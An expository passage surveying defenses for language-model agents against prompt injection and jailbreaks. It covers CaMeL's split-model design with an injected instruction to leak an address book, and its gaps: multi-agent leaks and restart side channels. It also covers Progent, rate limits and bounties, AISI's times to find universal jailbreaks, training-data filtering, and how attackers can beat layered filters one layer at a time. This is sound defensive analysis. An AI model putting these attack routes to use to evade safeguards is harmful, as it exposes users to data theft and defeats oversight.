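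The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and describes how data moves through it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the start time in the latest picnic announcement and email it to Bob. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that opens the announcement, extracts the time and emails it to Bob. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. To extract the time, it passes the announcement to a second, quarantined model, which returns the time but cannot use tools. The interpreter stores the time with labels recording its source and who may read it. Before sending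 the email, it checks the labels against a security policy.

Suppose the announcement also contains an attacker's instruction to send the user's address book to a stranger. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it can only return a wrong time. The program has no step that sends an address book, and the planning model never reads the attacker's text.

The labels matter when a task has to take a sensitive detail, such as the recipient's address, from an outside source. An attacker could then change the address without changing the program. A policy can stop this by forbidding the agent to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted page.

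This protection does not depend on recognizing the injection, so the attacker gains little by rewording it. However, the agent can do fewer tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended system.

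*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports less favorable results from an independent test of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Strict policies rule out tasks that require the agent to act on outside information, such as paying a bill found in a file.

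With the policies off, a few attacks succeeded. Separating the models should have been enough in two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, because the attacker needed an action that a sensible plan would never include. The separation still failed twice, on a task where the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model had written a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, so the attacker could again control what the agent did.

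Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which a program can declare outside data trustworthy. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label could have helped, because the real bill and the false one would have come from the same place. Someone would have had to judge whether the bill was plausible, which again depends on what the text means.

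### What the separation leaves open

Labels can also miss information. CaMeL labels a value if a step that depends on a secret changes it, but a value that stays the same may also reveal the secret. Garby and colleagues point out that such leaks can also occur at the edge of the labeled system. If ordinary software restarts the agent each time the policy blocks it, the pattern of restarts can slowly reveal a secret. Their system has computer-checked proofs about how labels spread, but the proofs do not cover data that a program has declared trustworthy.

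An injected document can still make the agent give its user a misleading summary, a harm that involves no action and that CaMeL does not try to prevent. A user may also paste an attacker's text into the request, and the system will then treat it as trusted. Systems usually handle doubtful cases by asking the user for approval, but people who receive many such questions tend to stop reading them.

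Another gap appears when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how one agent can copy a value from outside text into the instructions it writes for a second agent, which then treats the whole message as trusted. The proposed remedy is to pass such values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached.

It is still uncertain how well these designs resist an adaptive attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* noted in June 2026 that most of the evidence for them came from static tests. Its experiment tested Progent, a related defense that checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the average attack success rate on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to exploit it succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack targeted the only part of Progent that uses a language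 model, the part that writes and updates the permissions.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from a single handmade attack whose gentler wording, according to the paper, may have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A stronger attacker might look for a harmful goal that the agent can reach using only permitted actions.

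### Making attempts expensive

Attackers in these tests could try as often as they liked, but an AI company can limit requests per account and close accounts that look malicious. Anthropic suggested watching for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, though it did not do this in the public test.

Suppose an attacker needs *n* attempts to find a jailbreak, the filter flags a fraction *f* of them, and the company closes an account after *k* flags. The attacker then needs about

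*n* × *f*/*k* accounts

In the test of the final two-stage system, participants made about 114 attempts an hour, a rate at which an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. If the filter flags half of them and the company closes an account after ten flags, the attacker needs around 170 accounts. Getting that many is easy if each requires only an email address, but much harder if each requires a different person's identity document. An identity check works somewhat like the reputation of an email domain, because it makes a ban harder to escape. Criminals can still buy stolen identities or hijack existing accounts.

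Honest users should rarely reach ten flags by chance. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 requests gets half a flag on average. But false alarms are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a strict rule would tend to lock out chemists.

Bans and rate limits mainly hinder the search for a working jailbreak. Once an attacker has one that raises no flags, they can use it from a new account or sell it. They can do much of the searching elsewhere, such as on an open-weight model, if the technique also works on the target model. These measures do little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

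A bug bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of using it. The company learns of the weakness sooner, which shortens the time it stays open. Bounties also give a rough idea of what an attack costs. Two days into its public test, Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and somebody earned it within the week. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all to the four people who got through every question. An attacker with a similar budget could presumably have hired someone equally skilled.

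### How long do experts need?

AISI measures the effort more directly, by recording how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get biological misuse information from the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than 7 hours and required a new technique. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of defense, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to fixing known jailbreaks faster.

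AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost only $1,400. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, but a novice can also use a jailbreak that an expert has published.

The newest figure, from spring 2026, is six hours, the time AISI spent developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives the time as about six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterward, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

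The drop from seven hours to six does not necessarily mean that defenses got weaker, because the two figures are for different subjects. Developers protect biology most heavily, partly because harmful biology requests have fewer legitimate uses than cybersecurity requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives an example from AISI's testing in which biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock and other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

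Each of these times describes one team's work on one system, so small differences mean little. The experts' methods have also improved over the years, which makes the increase from minutes to hours more impressive. Better models alone do not seem to explain the increase. Across the systems in a public contest, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. The amount of work the developer had put into its defenses mattered most.

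### Removing the knowledge

All the measures above depend on a company running the model and monitoring its use. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply train away its refusals. Developers can prepare for this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that less of it can be extracted from the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes such filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models.

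Here, an adaptive attacker would train the model further to put the knowledge back. That takes suitable data, computing power and some skill, which is more than it takes to remove a refusal. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models removed the targeted abilities and largely spared others, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

An attacker may not need to retrain the model if the model can look the information up. AISI's 2025 report found that models could already retrieve specialized biological data from online databases when given only general instructions. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find and hard for a model to work out.

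Hacking is a difficult case. AISI calls AI models' cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" because they serve both attackers and defenders. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing the program, so a developer may be unable to remove that understanding without making the model worse at programming.

### Do layers add up?

Developers increasingly combine several of these measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they place safeguards in a model's training, use and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm. The benefit looks large in static tests. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their prototype test, 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% when they added the prompt classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

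An attacker who can work on one layer at a time has an easier job than these figures suggest. Suppose there are two filters, and each lets through one in 1,000 of the changes an attacker might try. If the filters make independent mistakes and the attacker sees only the final result, finding a change that passes both takes about a million attempts. But if the attacker can tell which filter blocked a request, they can find a change that passes the first in about 1,000 attempts, keep it, and look for another that passes the second. This takes about 2,000 attempts in total, because the attempts needed for each filter are added instead of multiplied.

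The real difficulty lies somewhere in between, because a change that gets past one filter may make it harder to get past the other. Carlini and Wagner came close to the attacker's best case, since fooling an image classifier and its detector together was only slightly harder than fooling the classifier alone. By contrast, two attacks that got around Anthropic's older classifiers by splitting up requests and disguising answers also made the language model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a set of hard science questions, where Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other.

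Layers also help more if they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes were more independent between their probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. They tested this on about 7,000 old exchanges, so the result does not show how well the combination would work against someone trying to fool both.

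The order of the layers matters too. In the final two-stage system, the second classifier checks only what the probe has flagged. This saves a lot of money, but an attacker who fools the probe doesn't have to fool the classifier as well. Setting the probe to flag far more traffic than the system will refuse reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

An operator can make the layers harder to attack separately by giving the same refusal no matter which layer blocked a request, and by closing accounts that receive too many refusals. Neither step protects a layer that attackers can study on their own computers, such as a filter with public parameters.
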